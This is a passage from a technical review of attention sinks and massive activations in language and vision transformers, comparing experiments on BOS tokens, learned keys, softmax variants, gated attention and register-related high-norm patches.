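| Llama 3.1 70B | 80 | 5,120 | 73.5% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 126 | 16,128 | 78.3% |

The trend matches the prediction, but depth, heads per layer and total size all increase together, so the comparison can't show that depth makes the sinks necessary.

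The context-length experiment was better controlled. Barbero and colleagues trained models with about 120 million parameters on 5 billion tokens each, varying the context length but not the number of tokens per step. Sinks were almost absent at a length of 128 and became much more common at longer lengths before levelling off. All the models reached similar losses.

### When the BOS token becomes the sink

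If sinks only limit mixing, any first token could serve as the sink, not just the BOS token. Barbero and colleagues tested this by changing how they packed training data. Developers usually join documents and cut the result into fixed-length chunks, so one chunk can contain several documents. With an ordinary causal mask, tokens can attend to earlier documents in the chunk, which intra-document masking prevents.

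The researchers trained models of the same size on 30 billion tokens, in chunks of 2,048 tokens. They placed a BOS token at the start of every chunk, placed one before every document, or left it out. For models trained without a BOS token, an end-of-document marker served as one at test time. When the BOS token was fixed at the start of the chunk, every token in the chunk could attend to it, even with intra-document masking.

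| Masking | BOS token in training | Test input | Sink ratio | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | none | marker + text | 65.1% | 2.69 |
| Causal | none | text | 65.2% | 2.70 |
| Causal | start of chunk | BOS + text | 90.8% | 2.69 |
| Causal | start of chunk | text | 0.1% | 7.56 |
| Intra-document | none | text | 28.2% | 2.67 |
| Intra-document | before each document | BOS + text | 83.3% | 2.67 |
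| Intra-document | before each document | text | 50.2% | 2.68 |
| Intra-document | start of chunk | BOS + text | 90.6% | 2.67 |
| Intra-document | start of chunk | text | 0.0% | 7.78 |

When every training chunk began with the BOS token, the models learned to use that token as the sink. Removing it eliminated the sink and raised perplexity from about 15 to about 1,900. In the other models, an ordinary first word could serve as the sink instead.

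This weakens the evidence from the Shakespeare experiment. If Gemma 7B depends on its BOS token to a similar degree, removing the token damages the whole model, and the wider spread of the change could be a result of that damage.

The sink ratio also ranged from 28% to 91% among models with nearly the same loss, so a model of this size can evidently predict text about as well with far fewer sinks. Intra-document masking shortens the text that a token can attend to, which may reduce the need for sinks.

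When attention is masked between documents during training, a sequence has several candidates for a sink, because the first token of each document can attend only to itself. Li and colleagues turned a later token into a sink by letting it attend only to itself. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* reports the same result, along with massive activations, in five models, though the effect was weaker in Mistral-7B-v0.3.

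Barbero and colleagues conclude that sinks seem always to form at the first token, but a learned marker can move the sink elsewhere. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) replaced one token of a text with an end-of-sequence marker at various positions. In models with standard attention, the marker was the strongest sink in 88% to 95% of tests. Without a marker, the sink formed at the first position. Earlier tokens can't attend to a marker in the middle of a text, which makes it a poor choice for limiting mixing. Its role as a sink therefore probably reflects what the model learned about that token.

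### Compression in the middle layers

In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) connect sinks to compression valleys in language models. A compression valley occurs in the middle layers, where the hidden states of a text appear to occupy very few directions.

The measurement puts the hidden states in a table with one row per token. A singular value decomposition splits the table into perpendicular directions, each with a share p of the total squared length. The entropy of these shares, −sum of p × log p, is near zero when one direction has almost all of the squared length.

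One massive-activation token is enough to cause this. Let M be the squared length of the BOS token's vector and R the total squared length of all the others. Then

largest share ≥ (M + αR) / (M + R)

where α, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the other vectors align with the BOS token's. The proof projects every vector onto the BOS direction, which keeps all of M and a fraction α of R. If the BOS vector has a length of 1,000 and 99 others have a length of 10, the largest share is at least 99%, even with α = 0.

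In six models with 410 million to 8 billion parameters, the BOS token's norm rose, the entropy fell and the sink ratio rose at the same depth. When researchers removed the first feed-forward block's contribution to the BOS token in LLaMA3-8B, the entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02, and the sink ratio fell from between 85% and 100% to zero. Massive activations therefore cause both the drop in entropy and the attention sinks in this trained model, although models with other normalization can form sinks without them.

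Under the theorem, the 99 shorter vectors could remain as different from one another as before, even though the name "compression" suggests that ordinary tokens become more alike. If they did converge, that would be the over-mixing that sinks are supposed to prevent. Measuring the entropy without the BOS token would show whether they converge.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues build on these results with a broader theory called Mix-Compress-Refine. In roughly the first 20% of layers, heads spread their attention widely. From there to about 85% of the depth, massive activations compress the matrix of token representations, and sinks stop most mixing between tokens. In the last layers, the token norms become more equal, and many heads attend sharply to the token itself or the one before it.

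They also found that simple classifiers trained on hidden states worked best between 25% and 75% of the model's depth, while next-word prediction kept improving through the last layer. They attribute the first result to compression. But a fixed BOS token has the same vector in every text, so its dominance of the table can't help a classifier tell texts apart. Any benefit would have to come from changes in the other tokens' vectors.

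*Attention Projection Mixing with Exogenous Anchors* (2026) finds the same three phases in a standard transformer, but much weaker sinks and no clear valley in models with gated attention. It suggests that gates reduce the need for a compression phase. A simpler possibility is that gates shrink the massive activations, which removes the valley.

Barbero and colleagues, however, describe the middle layers of Llama 3.1 as more active than the rest, meaning that these layers have fewer strong sinks. Different thresholds may explain the disagreement. A head that gives the BOS token half of its attention is a sink head at the 30% threshold of Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues but not at the 80% threshold of Barbero and colleagues.

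### Separate roles for sinks and massive activations

According to *Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* (ICML 2026), attention sinks reduce mixing among ordinary tokens by drawing their attention away from one another, and massive activations reduce mixing between those tokens and the sink.

The second role makes sense if massive activations keep the sink token's value vector short, as it is in LLaMA3-8B. Without them, heavy attention to the first token could copy its content into other tokens. The paper's intervention supports this explanation, because removing the sink token's value vector could bring the sinks back even when massive activations were fully suppressed.

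The paper also says its theory explains how gates, normalization and added key and value biases can remove massive activations while largely preserving sinks. But not every gate preserves sinks, which almost vanished when Sun, Canziani and colleagues used gates that depend on the hidden state.

### Training only on long contexts

Sun, Canziani and colleagues also tested the effect of context length in their 7-billion-parameter models by changing which positions in a text counted towards the training loss. With a range of 1,024 to 4,096, for example, the model learned only from predictions made with at least about a thousand tokens of context.

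| Positions in the loss | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 256 | 12.4 | 42.1% | 5,411 |
| 1 to 1,024 | 10.6 | 46.3% | 4,442 |
| 1 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |
| 1,024 to 5,120 | 10.1 | 8.0% | 42,365 |
| 2,048 to 4,096 | 10.6 | 1.2% | 7,193 |
| 2,048 to 6,144 | 10.0 | 5.8% | 30,634 |

The last four models have the fewest sinks, but they should have the most if longer contexts require more sinks. Raising the maximum from 256 to 4,096 tokens while keeping the early positions also made little difference. This is compatible with the results for small models if the sink ratio levels off by about 256 tokens, but it doesn't support the idea that sinks keep increasing with length.

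Sun, Canziani and colleagues conclude that sinks serve short-range prediction. They observed that sink heads otherwise attend mostly to nearby tokens, and propose that the sink lets these heads ignore distant text when it doesn't help. A sink can do this by acting as a threshold, but not by shifting attention from distant tokens to near ones, because it leaves the ratio between their weights unchanged. Suppose the sink has a logit of 10 and 4,000 distant tokens have logits of 0. A nearby token with a logit of 12 gets 86% of the attention. If its logit is 0 instead, the sink gets 85% and the distant tokens share 15%. Without the sink, the distant tokens would get nearly all of the attention in that case.

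The collapse of the sink ratio is less certain than the table suggests, because the researchers measured it on texts of 64 tokens and looked for a sink only among the first 32. The last four models never learned to predict anything at those positions, but their heads might still use sinks at the positions where they did learn to predict. The very large activations show that some token still stood out, and the sink could also have moved further into the text, since Gu and colleagues found that it can form on any of several early tokens excluded from the loss.

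Even the flat ratio in the first three models doesn't rule out stronger sinks in long texts. A head needs a higher sink logit to keep the same share of attention on the sink among 4,096 tokens as among 256, but counting the heads that give the sink more than 30% of their attention in a short text might not reveal that increase. Measuring attention at the trained positions and on full-length texts would test the prediction properly.

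### One behaviour or two explanations

When a sink's value vector is close to zero, attending to it adds almost nothing to a token's representation and prevents mixing with other tokens. Barbero and colleagues accept both descriptions. In the Gemma 7B head that responds to apostrophes, they found that the BOS token had the shortest value vector and the apostrophe the longest, so the head adds little by default and much more when an apostrophe triggers it.

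On the no-op reading, a head uses the sink when it has nothing useful to add for a token. On the mixing reading, the sink keeps tokens from accumulating too much information from one another over many layers, even if some of that information would be useful. Sinks should therefore depend mainly on the input if the no-op reading is right, and on the size and depth of the network if the mixing reading is right.

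Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues compared prompts with strong and weak sinks. Mixing differed mainly in the middle and late layers and stayed nearly constant in the early layers. This is consistent with heads switching off when they aren't needed for a prompt. A general need to limit mixing could still set the average level of sink attention, with the prompt determining the variation around it.

The idea that sinks limit mixing between tokens has more trouble explaining why heads use a sink. A token can attend to itself, which brings in nothing from other tokens. Many late-layer heads do this, and middle-layer heads could limit mixing the same way. An advantage of attending to a sink with a short value vector is that the head also avoids adding the token's own value vector.

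Results from vision transformers also suggest that limiting mixing is not enough. Fesser and colleagues disrupted the output when they replaced a no-op sink's value vector with an ordinary token's, even though the attention weights in that layer stayed the same. They also show that adding exactly the same vector to every token preserves the differences between tokens. Small variations in attention to the sink would change those differences only a little, so the damage probably came at least partly from the unwanted content itself.

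A more direct experiment would compare two ways of reassigning the sink's share of attention. Each token would give that share to itself in the first version and spread it over the other ordinary tokens in the second, with the outputs rescaled to the same length in both. If mixing does the harm, only the second version should hurt performance much, but if any unnecessary output does harm, both should. Training models under each condition would avoid the problem that a finished model has adapted to its sink. Another test would be to vary only the number of layers, because the mixing explanation predicts stronger sinks in deeper models and the no-op explanation gives no clear reason to expect them.

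## What happens when the model is given an explicit substitute

If attention sinks do a particular job, a model with another way to do that job should form few or no sinks. Researchers have tested this by training language models with an added part, such as a learned key or a gate, and measuring whether sinks still appear. Adding the part from the start of training avoids the problem that a trained model already relies on its sinks.

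The sink can also move to the substitute instead of vanishing. If a head stops attending to the first token but gives 80% of its attention to a learned key, it still has a sink, but one outside the text. The substitute's design then shows what components a sink needs. If attention returns to ordinary tokens instead, the model can work without a sink.

### A token reserved for the sink

The simplest substitute is an extra token with a learned starting vector, placed before every training text. In 2023, Xiao and colleagues trained a model with 160 million parameters this way, and the extra token became the sink. In their streaming test, the model needed only that one initial token in the cache to reach its best perplexity, while an ordinary model of the same size needed more than one. A BOS token at the start of every training chunk also became the sink in the models of Barbero and colleagues,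 where it raised the sink ratio from 65% to 91%.

Giving a model a reserved sink token does not prevent massive activations. Sun, Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2 with and without one, and the two models performed equally well and both had massive activations. This is probably because the token supplies only a starting vector. Every attention block still computes the token's key from the residual stream, so the model needs a way to keep that key distinct in every layer. Reserving a token therefore determines where the sink forms but reveals little about what the sink does.

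### Learned keys and values

A third GPT-2 in the same experiment gave each head its own extra key k′ and value v′. These are parameters of the head, so no token has to carry them through the residual stream. For token i, the learned key receives the weight

a′(i) = exp(q(i) · k′ / √d) / (exp(q(i) · k′ / √d) + sum over j of exp(logit(i,j)))

where d is the length of the head's key vectors, and the head's output is

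a′(i) · v′ + (1 − a′(i)) · (ordinary attention output for token i)

The split is the same as for a head with a sink token, except that v′ replaces v_sink. The smallest GPT-2 has 144 heads with 64-entry keys, so it would gain only 18,432 parameters. The third model performed as well as the other two but had no massive activations, and its largest values grew gradually with depth.

Sun, Chen and colleagues conclude that models learn massive activations to build these biases out of tokens. The result supports that conclusion but doesn't favour the constant-bias reading over the no-op reading. The vector v′ is fixed, but its weight depends on the query, so a head can add nearly all of v′ for one token and almost none for the next. If training makes v′ short, a head can be switched off by putting nearly all of its attention on the learned key.

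Gu and colleagues added a learned key and value to their small models, and attention moved from the first token to the new key. This also happened when they fixed the value at zero, so that the key absorbed attention without contributing anything. A head evidently doesn't need the sink to supply a constant vector.

Learned keys and values don't remove massive activations from every model. The original test used only a small GPT-2, so Owen and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 on 50 billion tokens and a 1-billion-parameter Llama-style model on 100 billion. They conclude that the method is "model-specific". In their experiments, combining it with Target Variance Rescaling, which rescales weights to control extreme values, reduced massive activations while preserving performance on language tasks.

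The need for a second method suggests that providing a key doesn't always prevent large activations. Owen and colleagues also began every document with a BOS token, which already gave the heads a fixed key. A model might therefore keep using the BOS token and leave the new parameters unused. Comparing attention on the BOS token with attention on k′ would show whether this happens.

### An extra term in the softmax

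A smaller change leaves out the value vector altogether. In a 2023 essay, *Attention Is Off by One*, Evan Miller proposed adding 1 to the denominator of the softmax:

α(i,j) = exp(logit(i,j)) / (1 + sum over m of exp(logit(i,m)))

Adding 1 to the softmax denominator has the same effect as adding a key whose logit is always 0 and whose value vector is zero. The weights on real tokens can then add up to less than one. If 100 tokens all have logits of −8, their exponentials add up to 0.034, so together they receive about 3% of the attention and the head adds almost nothing. If their logits are 0 instead, they receive 99%.

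The fixed 1 in the softmax denominator becomes less effective as the text grows. If 4,000 tokens each have a logit of −8, their exponentials add up to 1.34 and they receive 57% of the attention. A head can compensate by lowering its logits, or the 1 can be replaced with exp(s), where s is a learned parameter of the head called a sink logit. With s = 5, the same tokens receive less than 1%. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, use a learned term of this kind in every head.

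Evidence is mixed on whether the extra term removes the sink. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists Miller's change among those that show promise against sinks. But Xiao and colleagues trained a 160-million-parameter model with the extra 1, and it still used early tokens as sinks and broke down when the first tokens left the cache. A logit fixed at 0 may be harder for a head to use, because the head can shift attention to the extra term only by lowering the logits of all real tokens, while a sink token's logit can vary with the query. gpt-oss uses sink logits, which shows that they are practical at scale but doesn't by itself show how much attention its first tokens receive.

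### Exact zeros and unnormalized weights

*Quantizable Transformers* proposed two remedies for its own diagnosis that heads push logits apart because softmax never gives an exact zero. One of them, clipped softmax, stretches each softmax weight p and cuts off whatever falls outside the range from 0 to 1:

clipped weight = clip((ζ − γ) × p + γ, 0, 1)

Here γ is zero or slightly negative and ζ is at least 1. With γ = −0.03 and ζ = 1, every weight below about 0.029 becomes exactly zero. A head that spreads its attention evenly over 100 tokens gives each of them 0.01, so all its weights become zero and it adds nothing, even without a sink. Clipping also stops the gradient through those weights, so training no longer pushes the logits further apart.

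The cutoff depends on the length of the text, though. With 20 tokens, an even spread gives each token a weight of 0.05. Clipping reduces each weight to 0.0215, so they still add up to 0.43. A γ that suits long texts may therefore be too close to zero for short ones.

The other remedy multiplies the output of attention by a gate. Qiu and colleagues describe earlier work in which gating reduced both the extreme concentration of attention and the outliers in BERT and vision transformers. Those models are much smaller than current language models and have no causal mask, so the result didn't show what gating would do in a large text generator.

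Gu and colleagues removed the sum constraint itself. They replaced the softmax with a sigmoid, which computes each weight separately:

α(i,j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−logit(i,j)))

With sigmoid attention, the weights of 100 tokens with logits of −8 add up to only 0.034. Sinks did not emerge in sigmoid models with up to 1 billion parameters, and these models have no extra key to which a sink could have moved. When the researchers divided the sigmoid weights by their sum, so that they again added up to one, sinks returned. Together with the ReLU experiments of Guo and colleagues, this is strong evidence that heads form sinks because their weights have to add up to a fixed amount.

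Removing the requirement that attention weights sum to one gives weaker evidence about why heads learn small weights. Without this requirement, a head can use small weights either to add nothing when it has nothing useful to add or to keep mixing between tokens low throughout the text. Researchers can use gates to separate these explanations, because they can choose which information determines whether a gate opens.

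### Gates on a head's output

Qiu and colleagues compared more than 30 versions of gated attention. Their main design keeps the softmax and multiplies each head's output by numbers between 0 and 1:

gated output(i) = sigmoid(W × h(i)) ⊙ output(i)

where h(i) is the normalized hidden state of the token that is attending, W is a learned matrix, and ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. A cheaper version computes just one number per head.

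Suppose a head has a sink whose value vector is zero. If a share a(i) of token i's attention goes to the sink, the head's output for that token is (1 − a(i)) times the weighted mean of the other tokens' values. Multiplying that mean by a gate of 1 − a(i) gives the same output without any attention on the sink, so a gate can replace a no-op sink exactly. It can't replace a sink with a large value vector, because a gate only scales the weighted mean and can't add a fixed vector.

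The researchers tested the gates on mixture-of-experts models with 15 billion parameters, of which 2.54 billion were active for each token. The models were trained on 400 billion tokens. The table gives the attention on the first token, averaged over heads and layers, and the largest activation in each layer's hidden states, averaged over layers.

| Gate | Average gate value | Attention on first token | Largest activation | Perplexity |
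|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.03 |
| One value per entry of the head's output | 0.12 | 4.8% | 94 | 5.76 |
| One value per head | 0.17 | 7.3% | 98 | 5.79 |
| One value per entry, shared by all heads | 0.27 | 30.1% | 286 | 5.80 |
| On the value vectors instead | 0.22 | 29.7% | 125 | 5.82 |
| Constant, whatever the input | 0.34 | 36.4% | 471 | 5.92 |
| Limited to the range from 0.5 to 1 | 0.65 | 45.1% | 892 | 5.90 |

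A gate that can't go below 0.5 left the sink almost unchanged. It still responds to the input and makes the head's computation nonlinear, so these properties aren't enough to replace the sink unless the gate can also come close to zero.

The shared gate can come close to zero, but it turns all heads down at once, even though they do different work, and much of the sink remained. A gate on the value vectors depends on the token that supplies the information, so it can reduce that token's contribution to every later token but can't turn a head off for one query and leave it on for the next. With this gate, first-token attention fell by about a third and the largest activation fell by 88%, another case in which massive activations shrank far more than the sink.

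The size of the attention outputs is more direct evidence that the gate and the sink share a function. In the gated model, the average magnitude of the output was 0.71 before the gate and 0.05 after it, which is about the same as in the ordinary model with sinks. Qiu and colleagues take this as a sign that the gate and the sink may both filter out irrelevant information.

The gain in perplexity, however, doesn't measure how much a sink hurts the model, because the gate also adds nonlinearity between a head's value and output matrices, which are otherwise two linear steps in a row. Normalizing each head's output, which also adds nonlinearity, lowered perplexity from 6.03 to 5.85 without a gate. Multiplying an output by a constant, however, is a linear step that the output matrix could absorb. The constant gate must therefore have helped by changing the course of training, not by adding nonlinearity,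 which Qiu and colleagues credit for the improvement.

### Stability and longer texts

Gates also made training more stable. Qiu and colleagues trained a 48-layer model with 1.7 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens. At a peak learning rate of 0.008, the ordinary model diverged, while the gated model reached a perplexity of 7.08. The ordinary model's best result, at a lower rate of 0.0053, was 7.36.

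The researchers suggest that smaller activations reduce rounding errors in 16-bit arithmetic, but one of their experiments shows that this explanation is incomplete. They clipped the outputs of an ordinary model's attention and feed-forward blocks to magnitudes of at most 300 or 100 before adding them to the residual stream. Training at the high learning rate still had convergence problems, so the size of the values in the residual stream can't be the only cause.

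The benefit was clearest on texts longer than those used in training. Qiu and colleagues continued training a gated model and an ordinary one on sequences of 32,000 tokens, then extended both models' context to 128,000 tokens with YaRN, a method that rescales the position encoding. The table gives their scores out of 100 on RULER, a set of long-context tests.

| Text length | Ordinary | Gated | Ordinary, after YaRN | Gated, after YaRN |
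|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 88.9 | 90.6 | 82.9 | 88.1 |
| 32,000 | 79.5 | 79.8 | 37.9 | 72.9 |
| 64,000 | – | – | 37.5 | 66.6 |
| 128,000 | – | – | 31.7 | 58.8 |

Before the extension, the models performed almost equally at 32,000 tokens, so the sink did little harm at lengths used in training. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the rescaling disturbs the attention pattern that sinks rely on, while a gate doesn't depend on position encoding. This is plausible, since a sink works only if its logit stays above the others by the right amount. The researchers acknowledge having no rigorous theory of the effect, and they didn't test whether the sink heads were the ones that failed.

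Qiu and most of the other researchers work on Alibaba's Qwen models, and Qwen3-Next adopted the gate in September 2025, according to *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*. The per-head version adds only 1.6 million parameters to a model of 15 billion.

### Gates that respond to the text and gates that don't

In 2026, Sun, Canziani and colleagues extended the comparison between constant and responsive gates by adding gates to their Llama-style model with 7 billion parameters. They separately varied the number of gate values per token and the information from which the model computes those values.

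| Gate depends on | Gate values | Sink ratio | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | – | 46.0% | 3,818 | 10.1 |
| Current hidden state | one per channel | 4.5% | 202 | 10.0 |
| Current hidden state | one per head | 6.4% | 186 | 10.1 |
| Current hidden state | one per token | 31.2% | 316 | 10.2 |
| Nothing (constant) | one per channel | 42.2% | 1,922 | 10.1 |
| Nothing (constant) | one per head | 41.3% | 1,884 | 10.1 |
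| Nothing (constant) | a single value | 44.3% | 1,797 | 10.2 |
| Position in the text | – | 41.1% | 1,755 | 10.1 |
| The token's input vector | – | 31.1% | 1,966 | 10.0 |

The number of heads with a sink fell from about 470 to between 46 and 66 out of 1,024 when the gate depended on the current hidden state and each head had its own value. With constant gates, more than 420 heads still had a sink. Perplexity barely changed. Sun, Canziani and colleagues slightly overstate the result when they write that the per-channel and per-head gates eliminate sinks "entirely".

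The constant gates serve as a control. A constant gate gives the model no new ability, because training can already weaken a head permanently by shrinking its output matrix. It does add parameters and change the course of training, and the largest activation fell by about half. But the sinks mostly remained, so these side effects don't explain why sinks disappeared in the other models. Unlike a constant gate, the gates in those models can change a head's strength from one token to the next.

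This result favours input-dependent switching over a pure constant bias as the explanation for sinks. If heads used sinks mainly to add a fixed vector, the sinks should have survived regardless of what determined the gate, because a gate can't supply that vector. The feed-forward blocks may have supplied it instead in the gated models, but ordinary models also have feed-forward blocks and still form sinks.

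The result also limits the claim that sinks reduce mixing between tokens. If the heads only needed to mix less on average, smaller output matrices would have been enough. A mixing-based explanation would therefore have to include that the right amount of mixing depends on the token and its context, which is close to the no-op reading.

The gate based on the token's input vector depends on which word or word piece is attending but not on the context, and it lowered the sink ratio to 31.1%. Some heads, such as the apostrophe head in Gemma 7B, respond to particular tokens, and for these the token alone could be enough to determine when the head should switch off. Sun, Canziani and colleagues group this gate with the ones that fail to suppress sinks, but it lowered the sink ratio about as much as the gate computed from the full hidden state that applied one value to all heads.

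### How gates affect gradients

Gates could reduce massive activations without taking over the sink's function. The gradient account says that massive activations grow in response to the large gradients that sinks receive through their value vectors. With a gate, that gradient becomes

gradient for v_sink = sum over i of α(i, sink) × (gate(i) ⊙ g(i))

where g(i) is now the gradient with respect to the gated output. A gate of 0.1 cuts a token's contribution to a tenth even if the attention on the sink stays the same.

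*Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* compared versions of Pythia-410M with and without a gate, trained on 15 billion tokens. The gated version had smaller feed-forward blocks to offset the gate's parameters. In the gated version, average attention on the first token fell from 8.4% to 1.3%, and the average peak activation fell from 320 to 67. The gradient at the first token's value vector fell from 25 to 6 times the average for the other tokens.

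The pattern was similar in other models. In a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, first-token attention fell from 14.7% to 1.1%. In a Qwen model with about 1 billion, the largest single activation was 17,536 without the gate and 378 with it. Setting the gate to 1 in the trained Qwen model, without changing its weights, raised the gradient at the first token's value vector, which shows that the gate itself was keeping that gradient small.

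Weaker gradients can explain the smaller activations, but they probably don't explain the loss of the sink. Chen and colleagues reduced the same gradients with V-scale, and substantial sinks remained. Gating the value vectors in Qiu's experiments had a similar result. Both methods act on the information that the sink supplies, but neither lets a head switch itself off for a particular query. This suggests that the gate on a head's output both weakens the gradients that contribute to massive activations and removes the head's need to attend to a sink.

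The study's main contribution is a description of what the gate does to the attention output. When many tokens draw on the same sink, their outputs share a component. To detect it, the researchers arranged the outputs in a matrix Y with one row per token and D columns, standardized each column, and computed

C = Y Yᵀ / D

Each entry of C measures how similar the outputs of two tokens are. A component shared by many tokens produces an unusually large eigenvalue, which the researchers call a spectral spike. They compared it with (1 + √(T/D))², the largest eigenvalue expected if the outputs of the T tokens were random. In the gated Qwen model, the leading eigenvalue was closer to this limit after the gate than before it, and the corresponding direction depended less on the tokens that received the most attention.

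The gate seems to weaken the sink's pattern more than others, but this depends on the measure. Directions in C that aligned closely with the sink kept 74.0% of their variance after the gate, compared with 94.5% for directions that aligned weakly. In the unstandardized outputs, the two groups kept 4.7% and 4.4% of their energy, respectively. The gate therefore reduced the energy of nearly everything by about 95%, and its selective effect appears only in how similar the tokens' outputs are to one another. Replacing the gate's separate values with their average for each token removed most of this selectivity.

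A small sink can remain even with gates. An end-of-sequence marker placed three quarters of the way through a text was the strongest sink in 99% of tests with gates, slightly more often than without them. The marker received an average attention of 0.237 without gates and 0.086 with them. It might serve as a tag for a document boundary, or the attention to it might persist because it makes no difference when a gate is closed. Removing the marker's value vector in the gated model would help distinguish these explanations.

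Losing most of the sink didn't seem to change how well linear probes could predict the next word from the hidden states. The probes at first did much worse on the ordinary Qwen model than on the gated one, especially in the layers with massive activations. Standardizing each dimension and training the probes for longer made the results about equal. The large values had made the probes hard to train, so a poor probe result in these layers doesn't show that the information is missing.

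### The substitutes compared

The table's last column gives the interpretation that each result best supports. Percentages for gates on a head's output are for the 7-billion-parameter models of Sun, Canziani and colleagues.

| Substitute | Effect on attention sinks | Effect on massive activations | Reading supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved token | Move to the token | Remain in GPT-2 | None in particular |
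| Learned key and value | Move to the learned key | Vanish in GPT-2, but not in every model | No-op or constant bias |
| Learned key with a value of zero | Move to the learned key | Unclear | No-op |
| Extra 1 in the denominator | Early tokens still serve as sinks in a small model | Unclear | No-op, weakly |
| Clipped softmax | Weaken | Outliers shrink in BERT | No-op |
| Sigmoid attention | Vanish in models up to 1 billion parameters | Unclear | No-op or limit on mixing |
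| Gate on the value vectors | First-token attention falls from 46.7% to 29.7% | Shrink by 88% | Switching by query |
| Constant gate on a head's output | Sink ratio stays at 41% to 44% | Shrink by about half | None; serves as a control |
| One responsive gate for all heads | Sink ratio falls to 31.2% | Shrink by 92% | Switching head by head |
| Responsive gate for each head or channel | Sink ratio falls to between 4.5% and 6.4% | Shrink by about 95% | Input-dependent no-op |

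## High-norm patches in vision transformers

Register tokens, the substitute that vision researchers adopted, came out of a puzzle about DINO and DINOv2, two image models that Meta trained without labels. DINOv2, the newer model, does well at tasks such as estimating depth from a photograph, but Darcet and colleagues noticed that it was surprisingly bad at finding objects.

LOST is a method that compares a trained model's patch vectors and draws one box around the most likely object in each image. A box counts as correct if its overlap with a real object's box is more than half of the total area the two boxes cover. On the VOC 2007 photographs, LOST drew a correct box in 61.9% of images with DINO but only 35.3% with DINOv2.

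Maps of the [CLS] token's attention in the last layer suggested a reason. DINO's attention covered the objects, while DINOv2's had isolated bright spots in the background. The maps for DeiT-III, trained on labelled images, and OpenCLIP, trained to match images with captions, also had these spots. In the largest DINOv2 model, the spots were the high-norm patches, the 2.37% of patches whose vectors are roughly ten times as long as usual.

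### Which models have them

The largest DINOv2 model, ViT-g, has 40 layers and 1.1 billion parameters. Its high-norm patches separate from the others around layer 15 and appear only after the first third of training. Darcet and colleagues compared six sizes of DINOv2 and found high-norm patches in the three largest, starting with ViT-L at about 300 million parameters. They concluded that these patches appear in large models that have trained for long enough.

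In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) repeated the tests on more models. They also found no clear high-norm patches in the two smaller DINOv2 models they examined, so the size threshold holds within that family, but not elsewhere. OpenCLIP-B, with well below 300 million parameters, had at least as many high-norm patches as the much larger OpenCLIP-H. This result mainly corrects the conclusion Darcet and colleagues drew, since their own data already included outliers in OpenCLIP and DeiT-III at size B.

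Baxevanakis and colleagues also count DeiT3-S among the small models with outliers, but the evidence for it is weaker. Its norms form a single group with a long upper tail, from about 200 to 1,400, and its maps look noisy but lack the sharp spots seen in OpenCLIP-B.

The training objective matters as well as size. MAE, which learns to fill in hidden parts of an image, showed no artifacts. Darcet and colleagues suggest this is because its loss applies only to individual patches, so it never has to summarize the whole image. But an image-level objective can't be enough to produce artifacts, because DINO has one and its maps are clean.

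### High attention without a high norm

Darcet and colleagues used "artifact", "outlier" and "high-norm token" interchangeably. This causes no problems in DINOv2 ViT-g, where the map of [CLS] attention and the map of output norms look nearly identical. Baxevanakis and colleagues found that the two maps can differ in other models. In DINOv2-L, a patch could dominate the attention map but have an ordinary output norm. They call such a patch a high-attention token. This is close to the definition of an attention sink, but they measured attention only from the [CLS] token in the last layer.

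The last layer's queries, keys and values suggest how this happens. In DINOv2-L, certain patches had unusually long keys but short queries and values, and only a few of them also had high output norms. A long key can attract a lot of attention if it points in the right direction, whatever the token's output norm. In LLaMA3-8B, by contrast, the sink's key is short. The researchers found no pattern common to all the vision models they examined.

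Output norms can also miss large values from earlier layers. If a vision model cancelled its large values in the last few layers, as Llama models do, its output norms would look normal. In DINOv2-L, the norm maps worsened after the middle layers, improved for a few layers and then worsened again, so whether a model appears to have high-norm patches can depend on which layer is measured.

The original claim that artifacts are high-norm tokens holds for DINOv2 ViT-g, but high norm does not define artifacts in general. Clean attention maps and ordinary patch norms are therefore separate results when evaluating registers.

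### Redundant patches and favoured positions

Darcet and colleagues compared each patch with its four neighbours after the model had turned the patches into vectors but before any attention. The patches that later developed high norms were very similar to their neighbours, as patches of sky or plain wall would be, so the model could presumably discard their content without losing much.

Baxevanakis and colleagues confirmed that high-norm patches in DINOv2 ViT-g are more likely than normal ones to lie in areas with little information, by a factor of about 2.5. They found similar patterns in DeiT3-M and OpenCLIP-B. The relation was reversed in DINOv2-S, but that model has no real high-norm patches.

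The link was much weaker in two hierarchical models, which process an image in stages of decreasing resolution. Swin-S showed only a slight tendency towards redundant patches. In PVT-b2, the similarity between neighbours was close to zero for both kinds of patch, so redundancy couldn't distinguish them.

A patch's position also affects whether it has a high norm. Darcet and colleagues found that high-norm patches were more common near the edges of images, and that at some positions more than 20% of patches had high norms. They attribute this to photographers, who tend to put the subject in the middle. In the official DINOv2 model, high-norm patches were also more common along vertical stripes, regardless of what the patches showed. Darcet and colleagues traced the stripes to the way the training code shrank a 16-by-16 grid of position embeddings to 7 by 7. Correcting the resizing removed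 them.

SigLIP2, an image model that many vision-language systems use, is a more extreme case. Heinrich, Ranzinger and colleagues (2026), in *RADIO1D*, found three tokens that stood out at the same positions in every image. Each predicted the image's ImageNet class far better than the other patches did. Their indices are 13, 176 and 242, which all lie on the edge if the patches form a 16-by-16 grid. Because the positions are fixed, they don't depend on which patches are redundant in a given image, although the model may have learned that edge patches usually are. *RADIO1D* identified these tokens by how they differ from the other patches, not by their norms, so they may not all be high-norm tokens in the original sense.

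### What the probes found

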